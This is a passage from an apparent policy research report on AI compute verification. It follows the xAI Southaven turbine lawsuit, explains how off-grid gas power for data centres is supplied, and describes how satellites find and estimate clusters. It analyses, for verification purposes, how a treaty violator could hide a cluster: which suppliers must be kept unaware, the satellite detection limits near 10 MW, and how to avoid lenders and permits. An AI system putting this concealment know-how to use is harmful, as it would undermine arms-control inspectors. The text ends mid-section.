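In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continues. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The American military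 uses a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Meanwhile, the 12-month limit was about to expire for the oldest turbines. Because the permanent plant was late, the state and MZX Tech signed an order on 30 July that let 13 of them run until the end of the year. All 69 turbines must be removed by July 2027, according to *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (Campbell, 2026). MDEQ maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules.

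On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit, because Congress had meant to let citizens sue even when the authorities chose not to. She also considered the national-security concerns irrelevant to that question, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, that the NAACP has the right to sue, and that such lawsuits are constitutional. She accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the court was not bound by it, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

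The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main defence, but it decides a question of law. At this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their facts were true. The number of turbines, their capacity and their emissions are still allegations (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The court has not found xAI liable or set a penalty, and it had not ruled on the injunction when it issued the opinion. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal against the October refusal to dismiss the case (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

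A separate dispute concerns the 41 permanent turbines. MDEQ approved their permit in March, and the NAACP and two local groups appealed in April. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board held a hearing on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit.

The slow pace of this case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that exposure will stop a hidden cluster. The plaintiffs knew the plant's address, owner and approximate size, yet the turbines kept running throughout, and their number more than doubled between February, when the warning letter was sent, and July. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, while Anthropic, another AI company, has agreed to pay about $41 million a day for computing at the two Memphis sites. A treaty with inspectors and real sanctions might work faster,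 but the national government might have to approve the inspection, and in this case it defended the site because it valued the computing inside.

### Who knew what, and when

The companies that supplied the turbines knew about the plant early. The turbine lessor Solaris Energy Infrastructure had about 400 of its 600 megawatts serving xAI in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, and xAI accounted for 67% of its order book. The two also formed a joint venture to own 900 megawatts of turbines. A lessor this dependent on one customer knows that customer very well and has a lot to lose by upsetting it.

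Solaris trades on the New York Stock Exchange, so its investors could learn about the turbines as well. SpaceX disclosed more when it sold shares to the public in 2026. According to Cleanview, the prospectus listed an agreement to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, another $925 million of turbine orders, and the number of processors that the next expansion would add. A private company spending its own money would not have to publish any of this.

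Less is publicly known about the gas supplier at Southaven than about the one in Memphis. Cleanview noted that only a small domestic gas line served Colossus 2, but that matches MLGW's description of the data-centre building, which had no turbines. The complaint lists new gas lines among the construction work at the power plant. Running all 69 turbines at full power would use about twelve times as much gas as the first 148 megawatts at Colossus 1, so whoever supplies it must know that it feeds a power station.

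Neighbours could tell the turbines were running without seeing any documents. One NAACP member who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs at night because of them. Scientific American describes black fabric on the fence and a $7 million sound wall, neither of which kept the noise out of nearby homes. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in an adjoining neighbourhood, installed three air monitors, but they could not measure how much of the pollution came from the plant.

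Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* found few published details about the company's battery in Memphis, but 720 Tesla units were easy to count in a satellite image from July.

The table lists the parties that had some contact with the power supply. All of them could know the customer was an AI company, because xAI said so. The owner of a hidden cluster would claim a different purpose and might avoid some of these parties entirely. The table therefore shows who could have noticed a plant like this, rather than who would have recognised a violation.

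| Party | What it knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| MLGW, the city utility | Colossus 1's address, load and gas use; possible demand at Colossus 2 of up to 1,100 MW | From 2024 for Colossus 1; by May 2025 for Colossus 2 |
| TVA, the power producer | Colossus 1's 150 MW request and its ability to cut demand; later, Colossus 2's connection | By November 2024; August to November 2026 for the direct supply to Colossus 2 |
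| Shelby County Health Department | xAI's plan for 15 permanent turbines; campaigners' count of 35 | Early 2025; spring or early summer 2025 |
| MDEQ, the Mississippi regulator | The plan for Southaven, then the number and models of turbines | 25 July 2025, a week before the first turbines were on site, then regular updates |
| Solaris, the turbine lessor | The customer, and the size and location of the turbines it rented out | By mid-2025 |
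| Gas suppliers | The volume of gas, and so roughly how much power the turbines could make | From the start of large deliveries; MLGW had described the Memphis supply by May 2025 |
| Residents and campaigners | Noise, visible stacks, and turbine counts from overhead images | At Colossus 1, a count of 35 by June 2025; at Southaven, aerial images by October 2025 |
| Investors | Solaris's dependence on xAI; SpaceX's turbine purchases and planned expansion | 2025 for Solaris; 2026 for SpaceX |

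## What on-site generation requires and who supplies it

When xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis in 2024, hardly any other data centre ran on its own power. Two years later, American developers have announced more than a hundred on-site gas plants, and their orders, permits and fuel contracts show how much equipment and outside help such a plant needs. This section uses the example of a site that draws 100 megawatts, enough to run about 64,000 H100s and their cooling.

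### Turbines, engines and the alternatives

Gas turbines burn gas in compressed air and use the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, sort them by size. Industrial turbines produce tens of megawatts each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, produce 30 to 115 megawatts and can ramp up in five to eight minutes. The heavy-duty turbines that utilities favour produce about 400 megawatts, far too much for this site.

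Utilities and AI companies compete for turbines. Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026) puts the American wait for a new large turbine at roughly six years. A buyer can get one within a couple of years by paying another customer for its place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues cite one place that sold for 16% above the original price, or 46% above it with all other costs included.

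Small mobile turbines are easier to get. Vantage, a data-centre developer, trucked eight of them to a site in Virginia after the local utility said it could not connect the site for many years. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Vantage has run the plant since September 2025 and gets all of the site's power from it. Each turbine can produce about 16 megawatts, so the plant can produce roughly 130. The plant is probably the closest existing match for the power supply a large hidden cluster would need.

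Gas engines use pistons, like car engines, and produce between 0.5 and 20 megawatts each. Utilities want fewer of them, so AI companies face less competition, but a big order can still take years. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for Caterpillar generators with up to 1.7 gigawatts of output, according to Legal 500. OnePwr, a Texas company, had placed the orders two years earlier but apparently could not finance them. Delivery may take another two years. A larger engine plant will serve an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the plant's permit allows 620 engines. The campus was still under construction in October.

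Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that delays air permits. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders. Its cells have run at data centres for about a decade, mostly in installations of a few megawatts alongside a grid connection. Fuel-cell plants meant to power a whole AI campus are still either planned or recently ordered.

Solar panels burn no fuel, but they need a lot of land and storage. A site in Sparks, Nevada, described by Holbrook and colleagues, has 12 megawatts of panels, 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries and the grid as a backup. Panels in a desert produce perhaps 30% of their rated output on average, so these could support a steady load of 3 or 4 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would need about 350 megawatts of panels, covering about three square miles. It would also need 1,500 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through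 one winter night, and far more to get through a cloudy week.

No small commercial reactor powers a data centre yet, and Legal 500 expects the first useful ones in 5 to 10 years. A reactor can run for a year or more without refuelling, so the site would no longer need daily fuel deliveries. But its fuel is enriched uranium, which international inspectors already track in most countries.

| Technology | Size of one unit | Wait for new equipment | Spare capacity for a 100 MW load | Handling of load swings | At data centres in late 2026 |
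|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | About 16 to 400 MW | Past 2030 for large models; less for small, leased or resold ones | About 60 MW with 16 MW units | Poor without batteries | Operating; most of the capacity running in mid-2026 |
| Gas engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | Up to four years for one large order | About 28 MW with 4.25 MW units | Better, but usually with batteries | Largest plants under construction |
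| Fuel cells | Under 1 MW | Shorter than for turbines, by buyers' accounts | Small, because each unit is small | Poor without supercapacitors | Small plants operating; campus-sized ones planned |
| Solar with batteries | Any | No gas line to wait for | At least 250 MW of extra panels, plus batteries | Good, but weak in a short circuit | A few megawatts, with grid backup |
| Small reactors | A few MW to 300 MW | 5 to 10 years | At least one spare reactor | Poor without batteries | None |

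### Spare machines and batteries

An off-grid site has to own its spare capacity because it has no grid to fall back on. Suppose that each machine works 95% of the time and that they break down independently. Seven 16-megawatt turbines can carry the 100-megawatt load. If the owner installs ten (160 megawatts in total), at least seven will be working 99.9% of the time. With 4.25-megawatt engines, the site needs 24 running. If the owner installs 30 (128 megawatts in total), at least 24 will be working 99.94% of the time, about the same as the American grid's average availability of 99.93%.

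Real breakdowns are less independent than this, since a broken gas line stops every machine at once. But a cluster that trains models may not need the reliability of a public grid. Training software saves its progress regularly, so an outage wipes out hours of work rather than the whole run. Nine turbines would be enough about 99.2% of the time, and the owner would have to slow or stop some of the chips for the other three days a year. Crusoe, which runs the Sparks data centre, reported the same figure for its first seven months of continuous operation.

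Load swings are a harder problem. On a large grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators absorb a sudden change in demand, but an off-grid plant has only its own machines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load at xAI's first site jittered by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Such swings twist and wear out turbine shafts. Turbines with modern emission controls also pollute much more below about half of their rated output. Batteries can smooth out the swings. Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centres, says its clients install on average half as much battery power as gas power. At that ratio, this site's owner would buy perhaps 65 to 80 megawatts of batteries as well as the generators.

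Fuel cells change their output too slowly to match the chips' changing power demand, so they need supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it almost instantly. At the ratio suppliers gave Holbrook and colleagues, Oracle's planned 2.45-gigawatt plant in New Mexico would need 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing supercapacitor installation is 58 megawatts. Short circuits are also a problem for plants without spinning generators, because a breaker trips when it detects a surge of current. Engines and turbines readily supply that surge, but the electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit the current to at most twice its normal level.

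### What it costs

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a plant for 100,000 H100s, which draw 130 megawatts before cooling, would cost about $650 million. The chips would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so the plant would add around a fifth to the owner's hardware costs.

Anthropic's deal has a much lower price, $2 billion per gigawatt, even though it includes some engineering and construction. Much of the difference arises because that price is per gigawatt of generating capacity rather than per gigawatt of computing. OpenAI's Texas campus has a permit for 2,582 megawatts of engines to run 1,400 megawatts of computing, because it also has to power cooling equipment and keep spare engines. At that ratio, Anthropic's price would be about $3.7 billion per gigawatt of computing.

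These sums are small compared with an ordinary AI company's revenue. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that such a company can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days, assuming annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, uses $10 to $12 billion, which would lengthen the payback to about half a year. The higher figure covers what model developers charge their customers, and the lower one is probably closer to what data centres earn from renting out computing. Neither applies to a hidden cluster, because its owner cannot openly sell its output and would have to bear the cost of the power plant without that revenue.

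### Fuel for 100 megawatts

Engineers express a generator's efficiency as the heat it uses per kilowatt-hour, in British thermal units (Btu). Small gas turbines need about 10,000 Btu. The daily fuel for 100 megawatts follows in three steps:

1. 100 megawatts for 24 hours is 2.4 million kilowatt-hours.
2. At 10,000 Btu each, those take 24,000 million Btu of heat.
3. A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,040 Btu, so the site burns roughly 23 million cubic feet a day.

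Engines need somewhat less gas than turbines. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet a day to a campus at Hubbard, Texas, which Holbrook and colleagues estimate is enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. That is 20 million cubic feet a day for every 100 megawatts. At $3.50 per million Btu, the turbine plant's gas would cost $84,000 a day, or $31 million a year, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

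A pipeline can easily carry this much gas. A 36-inch line that Energy Transfer's subsidiary is building in Louisiana will carry a billion cubic feet a day, over forty times what the site needs. A pipe's capacity rises with roughly the 2.5th power of its diameter, so an 8-inch pipe would be enough at similar pressure and length. A pipe that size could serve a large factory, so the conspicuous parts are the digging and the filings and landowner agreements that come before it.

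Road deliveries avoid the digging but are easy to notice. A tanker of liquefied natural gas carries about 10,000 gallons, which expands to about 830,000 cubic feet of gas. A large trailer of compressed gas holds about 400,000 cubic feet.

| Cluster | Demand with cooling | Gas per day | Liquefied-gas tankers per day | Compressed-gas trailers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 16 MW | 3.6 million cubic feet | 4 or 5 | 9 |
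| 64,000 H100s | 100 MW | 23 million cubic feet | 28 | 58 |
| 100,000 H100s | 156 MW | 36 million cubic feet | 43 | 90 |

Generating 100 megawatts would require a tanker about every 50 minutes, day and night. Suppliers truck compressed gas to data centres, but usually only until a pipeline is ready. Below about 20 megawatts, trucks could plausibly supply a site permanently. With chips three years newer than the H100, a cluster with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s would need only one tanker a day.

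### Who replaces the utility

An off-grid owner needs no electricity account, but has to deal with most of these parties instead:

| Party | What it has to know | What it can remain unaware of |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment maker or lessor | The buyer or renter, the number of machines and usually the site, because its engineers start them up | What the electricity runs |
| Gas supplier | The daily volume, the delivery point and who pays | Whether the plant serves a data centre or a factory |
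| Pipeline company | The route, the pressure and the highest flow | Who uses the electricity |
| Air regulator | The owner on paper, the location, and the model and number of machines | The tenant and the chips |
| Installers | The size of the plant and the building its cables run to | Who owns the computers |
| Maintenance crews | How many hours the machines run, and how hard | What the chips compute |
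| Lenders | Who will pay for the power, under what contract and for how long | Whether a treaty register lists the site |

None of them has to know that the site breaches an agreement, and the utility didn't have to know either, so moving off the grid doesn't reduce the number of people who must collude. It does mean that more outsiders see part of the site, and the owner must tell them all a consistent story.

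Some owners hire a single company to do most of this work. VoltaGrid and its competitors own the generators, arrange the gas and sell the customer electricity under a long contract with penalties for outages. Holbrook and colleagues call them the new "BTM (behind-the-meter) utilities". The name is accurate because, like a utility, such a company has to measure the load and keep people near the site for years. An owner who left the utility for secrecy would therefore still have an outside company that knows how much power the site uses.

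Gas companies may also have reasons to publicise their contracts. Energy Transfer issued a press release about its first contract to supply a data centre, adding that it was discussing more, according to Grist's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*. A supplier that believed its customer was ordinary might do the same unless the contract forbade it. Pipelines also involve landowners. The builder of a private line in Texas can't force them to let it cross their land, so a single refusal can make the builder change the route.

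Air regulators get the most detailed description of the equipment. In the United States, they judge a plant by its potential to emit, which is the pollution it would release if every machine ran at full capacity all year. The 30 engines in the earlier example could emit about 123 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at 0.1 grams per kilowatt-hour, a rate that requires good emission controls. That is well below the 250 tons that trigger the full federal review, but above the 100 tons at which a plant needs a federal operating permit, with monitoring and regular reports. Even a lighter construction permit normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment.

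Permit files do not always contain much information about the customer. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant that got a standard permit in Texas within 26 days for a $900 fee. The state had checked that the equipment met its emission rules, but not whether the plant had a tenant, funding or a gas supply. Permit files are still very useful for counting plants. The Texas Tribune's *Developers propose more than 100 new gas power plants in Texas* (2025) describes how an environmental group used them, with other public records, to list 108 proposals. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could exempt it from the permit or keep the file secret.

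Building a combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, takes about one worker per two megawatts at the peak of construction. At that rate, a 128-megawatt plant would need around 65 people, though engines and simple turbines require different trades. Maintenance continues for the life of the plant. Caterpillar's example schedule includes a partial overhaul after 20,000 running hours. If 30 engines share the work of 24, each reaches that point in just under three years, so a mechanic will take one apart roughly every month. These routine visits give the mechanic a good chance to notice the AI cluster next door.

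Lenders may ask the most awkward questions, because they want to see a long contract with a customer who can pay. They are also the easiest party to avoid, since a rich company can pay for its plant outright, as xAI probably did, and a government can use its budget. A government may also own the gas company and have military engineers to run the machines. In that case, the equipment maker could be the only outside party involved, or there could be none if the country builds its own turbines.

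### How common self-supply has become

Companies have announced far more capacity than they have built, and counts of the total vary widely. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 American sites with plans for 56 gigawatts. By the middle of the year, Thomas counted 59 with about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned data-centre capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts were operating, three quarters of that at xAI's sites.

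| Count | Area | Announced or planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | World | 114 GW | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | United States | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, October 2026 | United States | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | 181 GW | Not given | Not given |

The first row comes from Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), the third from Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

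Cleanview's October figures are hard to reconcile with the growth it describes. Its *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and construction had roughly quadrupled. Those increases would bring Thomas's numbers to just under 4 gigawatts operating and between 4 and 5 under construction. The firm switched that month from occasional reports to a tracker that it updates daily, so it may have found more plants or changed how it classifies them. Holbrook and colleagues put the operating total at about 3 gigawatts, but they count the power of the computing equipment, and the generators supplying it would have a larger capacity.

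Many of the announced plants will never run. Fermi America says on its website that its enormous Texas campus is under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. Binding orders are a better guide to what developers intend. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of these, including about 20 placed in the second quarter of 2026. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026), for the data company Enverus, is the most cautious forecast here. It projects that on-site generation will serve 22.5 gigawatts of new American data-centre demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the total. Even that share would make self-supply common by the end of the decade.

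### Policies that favour it

Technology companies can keep the "build, bring, or buy" promise they made in March 2026 without generating power on site. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), paying for a new plant on the public grid is enough. The pledge also calls for companies to negotiate rates with utilities and lend their backup generators in a shortage, which assumes a grid connection. Twyman reports in *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers* that nearly 200 more parties later joined, including governors and electric companies. The pledge probably made private power plants more respectable, but it doesn't explain why companies build them. Anthropic was not among the seven original signatories, yet it became one of the largest buyers of on-site gas power within months.

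Changes in the law may matter more. MultiState (2025) lists Ohio and Utah among the states that now let large customers get power outside the regulated utilities. New Hampshire no longer counts an electricity provider as a public utility if it stays off the grid and does not cross a public road (New Hampshire General Court, *Title XXXIV*). The *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would do something similar at the federal level, but it remains a bill. Utility Dive explains that the exemption would end if the system joined the grid, and that environmental and zoning rules would still apply. Under such laws, air regulators still hold records of sites that utility regulators no longer track.

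Texas briefly gave data centres with their own power plants an advantage. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused grid connections for large data centres until the state had audited them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the pause did not cover self-powered sites, because they need no approval from the grid operator. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says only that such sites "may not be subject" to the order. It also notes that the audit asked who owned and controlled each project. A site that escaped the pause could therefore have avoided disclosing its ownership and control, which a treaty inspector would want to know.

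The advantage lasted seven weeks, until Abbott told the state's environmental agency on 21 September to halt permits for data centres as well. Gas plants need those permits. Campaigners found in the agency's public files 35 steps it had taken on data-centre permits in the following weeks, according to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026). The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports, and within days it had approved about 5 gigawatts of new on-site plants. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised another pause.

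### Ordinary plants and scarce machines

Koopmanschap and Barten worried that bring-your-own-power policies would make on-site plants normal, and that is happening in the United States. A gas plant beside a windowless building would have prompted questions in 2023. In October 2026, Cleanview said one of the country's largest on-site projects had started up with almost no media attention.

Most of these plants, however, serve well-known companies that would declare their clusters under a treaty. Inspectors could compare a list of the hundred or so plants with the register and visit those whose data centres were missing from it. That list is much shorter than one of the hundreds or thousands of data centres that draw 10 megawatts from the grid. A cheat would probably benefit less from blending in with other on-site plants than from the growing industry that supplies them. Its companies rent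 out generators, truck in gas and train mechanics, and their salespeople are now used to customers who want 100 megawatts at an undeveloped site.

The shortage of equipment makes it harder to hide an AI cluster that generates its own power. Few companies make large turbines, they know their customers, and their order books are full for years. The financial press reported Anthropic's purchase of OnePwr's place in the queue, and after Cleanview's first report the US Senate opened an inquiry into many of the companies named in it. But speculators order turbines without a site for them and then resell them, so the maker's original order may not show where a turbine ended up.

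Engines are harder to trace, and buyers are moving towards them. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, could make 3.5 gigawatts of engines in 2025 and plans to reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. The 30 engines that a 100-megawatt site needs would take up 3.6% of its 2025 capacity but only 1.3% of its planned capacity. Factories and hospitals use the same sorts of engine. Unless a treaty required manufacturers to report large deliveries, inspectors would have to ask each one for its sales records, and the search would get harder every year.

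Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which accounts for 165 of the 181 gigawatts in BloombergNEF's November count. Developers there build power plants mainly because the grid cannot connect their data centres soon enough. In a country whose utilities connect large customers quickly, grid delays would not explain why a data centre made all its own electricity.

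## What on-site power plants show to outside observers

An inspector who gets no help from turbine makers, gas companies or utilities can still look at a site from above. A data centre that makes its own power needs fans to remove heat, stacks for exhaust and usually a pipeline for fuel. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and some can also measure heat or pollution from the exhaust. Researchers have tried most of these methods on AI data centres, but only on sites whose owners were not trying to hide them.

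### Fans, stacks and substations

The sharpest commercially available satellite images have pixels 30 to 50 centimetres across. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what an analyst can recognise at 50 centimetres. Gas turbines stand in rows and have round exhaust stacks and square air inlets. Backup generators are smaller, plainer boxes. Cooling towers have fans several feet wide, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually visible only in images sharper than 30 centimetres. A substation is typically a grey lot with steel frames and transformers, although in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. Gas pipelines are usually underground, but the strip of land that crews clear to lay them is visible.

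Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites cover most land about every five days, but their pixels are ten metres across. A large cooling fan is smaller than one pixel, and a building for 10,000 H100s, which needs a footprint of about 2,000 square metres, covers only about 20 pixels. These images can show that somebody has cleared a field or put up a roof, but an analyst would need a sharper image to tell what the building is for.

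The Federation tried both kinds of image on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August.

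Ajman is good evidence that a company can't easily misreport its progress at a known address, but weaker evidence that outsiders could find a secret site. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards there, but nothing in it identified them as the beginnings of a data centre.

The second case was Colossus 1 in Memphis. An image from October 2025 showed three substations and 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 in xAI's permit. MLGW had published the capacities of two of the substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation's analyst estimated its capacity at about 150 megawatts, which agreed with MLGW's plans. This inference was sensible, but it relied on the utility's published figure.

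### Recognising a site and finding one

The usual size limit for satellite detection comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to classify sites as data centres or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

No site in the sample was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's detection limit could be well below 10 megawatts. The program missed no sites above 10 megawatts, but it could still miss some similar sites outside the sample. If the sample had included 20 sites above 10 megawatts, for example, a program that misses 14% of such sites would still have a 5% chance of finding all 20. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis. They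 add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit around 10 megawatts. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. They look odd beside a 2,000-square-metre building, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

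Searching a whole country is much harder than classifying a sample. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, so a program that mislabelled one in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false alarms. Images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million, though a government with its own satellites would not pay retail prices. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even large data centres without knowing where they are, because many look too generic.

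Epoch AI's survey shows how researchers get around this problem. They start with company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases, then use images to find the exact site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found undocumented sites by accident, such as two belonging to Amazon and Microsoft near a Meta data centre in Ohio.

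The survey has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the survey's coverage at 44% in September 2026, and its *Methodology* gives 45% for 6 November, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A small research group without access to secret records can evidently locate a large part of the industry.

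But the 45% figure doesn't measure the chance that Epoch would find a hidden cluster, because most of the owners had announced their sites or applied for permits, and the researchers looked for the biggest sites first. The 96 data centres Epoch AI lists have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each, while a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have 13 megawatts. Epoch warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts.

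Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above, but they need access to the airspace, which a government hiding a cluster can refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners actively conceal their sites, inspectors cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though this range is a judgement rather than a measured limit.

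### Estimating power from the fans

Once Epoch's researchers have found a data centre, they estimate its power from its cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. The calculation has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate each unit's capacity from its size, the number of fans and their diameter, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products.
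3. Multiply by the number of units, and divide by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the power of the computing equipment.
4. Multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 to include the power that the cooling and the rest of the building use.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual method.

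Few of the estimates can be checked this directly. According to the product specifications, a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI found that the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites. That comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, since the researchers had adjusted it using some of the same reference data. They expect 80% of their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 1, the method gave 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide for an inspector to infer much about the number of chips.

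The errors get larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch's researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

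On-site generation gives analysts another way to estimate a site's power. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, the researchers could compare the cooling equipment with substations, gas turbines and reports about the chips. Their six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147. If the turbines' ratings are known, they give a rough upper limit on the power an off-grid site can use, although spare turbines make that limit higher than the actual load.

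These readings also depend on what owners choose to reveal. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's notes on Colossus 2, in which Epoch inferred from Musk's earlier posts and from turbines that looked connected that 110,000 chips were running.

### Heat

Infrared images can show whether equipment is running. A plant of small gas turbines that delivers 100 megawatts of electricity also gives off nearly 200 megawatts of waste heat. The data centre turns the electricity into heat too, so the site releases almost 300 megawatts of heat, about three times as much as it would with power from the grid.

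The computing alone produces a lot of heat. Khazna planned 100 megawatts on a site of 100,000 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, roughly as much as midday sunlight. But fans blow most of the heat into the air, and a thermal satellite mainly measures surface temperature, so the site would look cooler than this figure suggests.

Most thermal satellites also record too little detail. Together, the American Landsat satellites pass over each place every eight days, and their thermal sensors have pixels 100 metres across. An exhaust stack three metres wide fills less than a thousandth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which might be enough to distinguish a hot stack from the equipment around it. The Federation suggests trying it on data centres as future research, but its own study used only visible and near-infrared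 light.

Clouds interfere with both kinds of image. In a thermal image, the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top instead of the ground, as *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains. Thin cloud can be more misleading, because it makes the ground look slightly cooler without hiding it. An inspector who saw no heat at a suspected plant would want several clear images before concluding that it was idle.

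Infrared imaging is better established at close range. Infrared images from the campaigners' flight over Southaven showed at least nine turbines running, and Epoch's researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. Baker and colleagues expect infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. None of these studies establishes the smallest plant that a thermal satellite could detect.

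### Nitrogen dioxide

Gas turbines also produce nitrogen oxides, because their flames are hot enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. A satellite instrument can measure how much of that light is missing and calculate how many molecules of the gas are in the column of air below.

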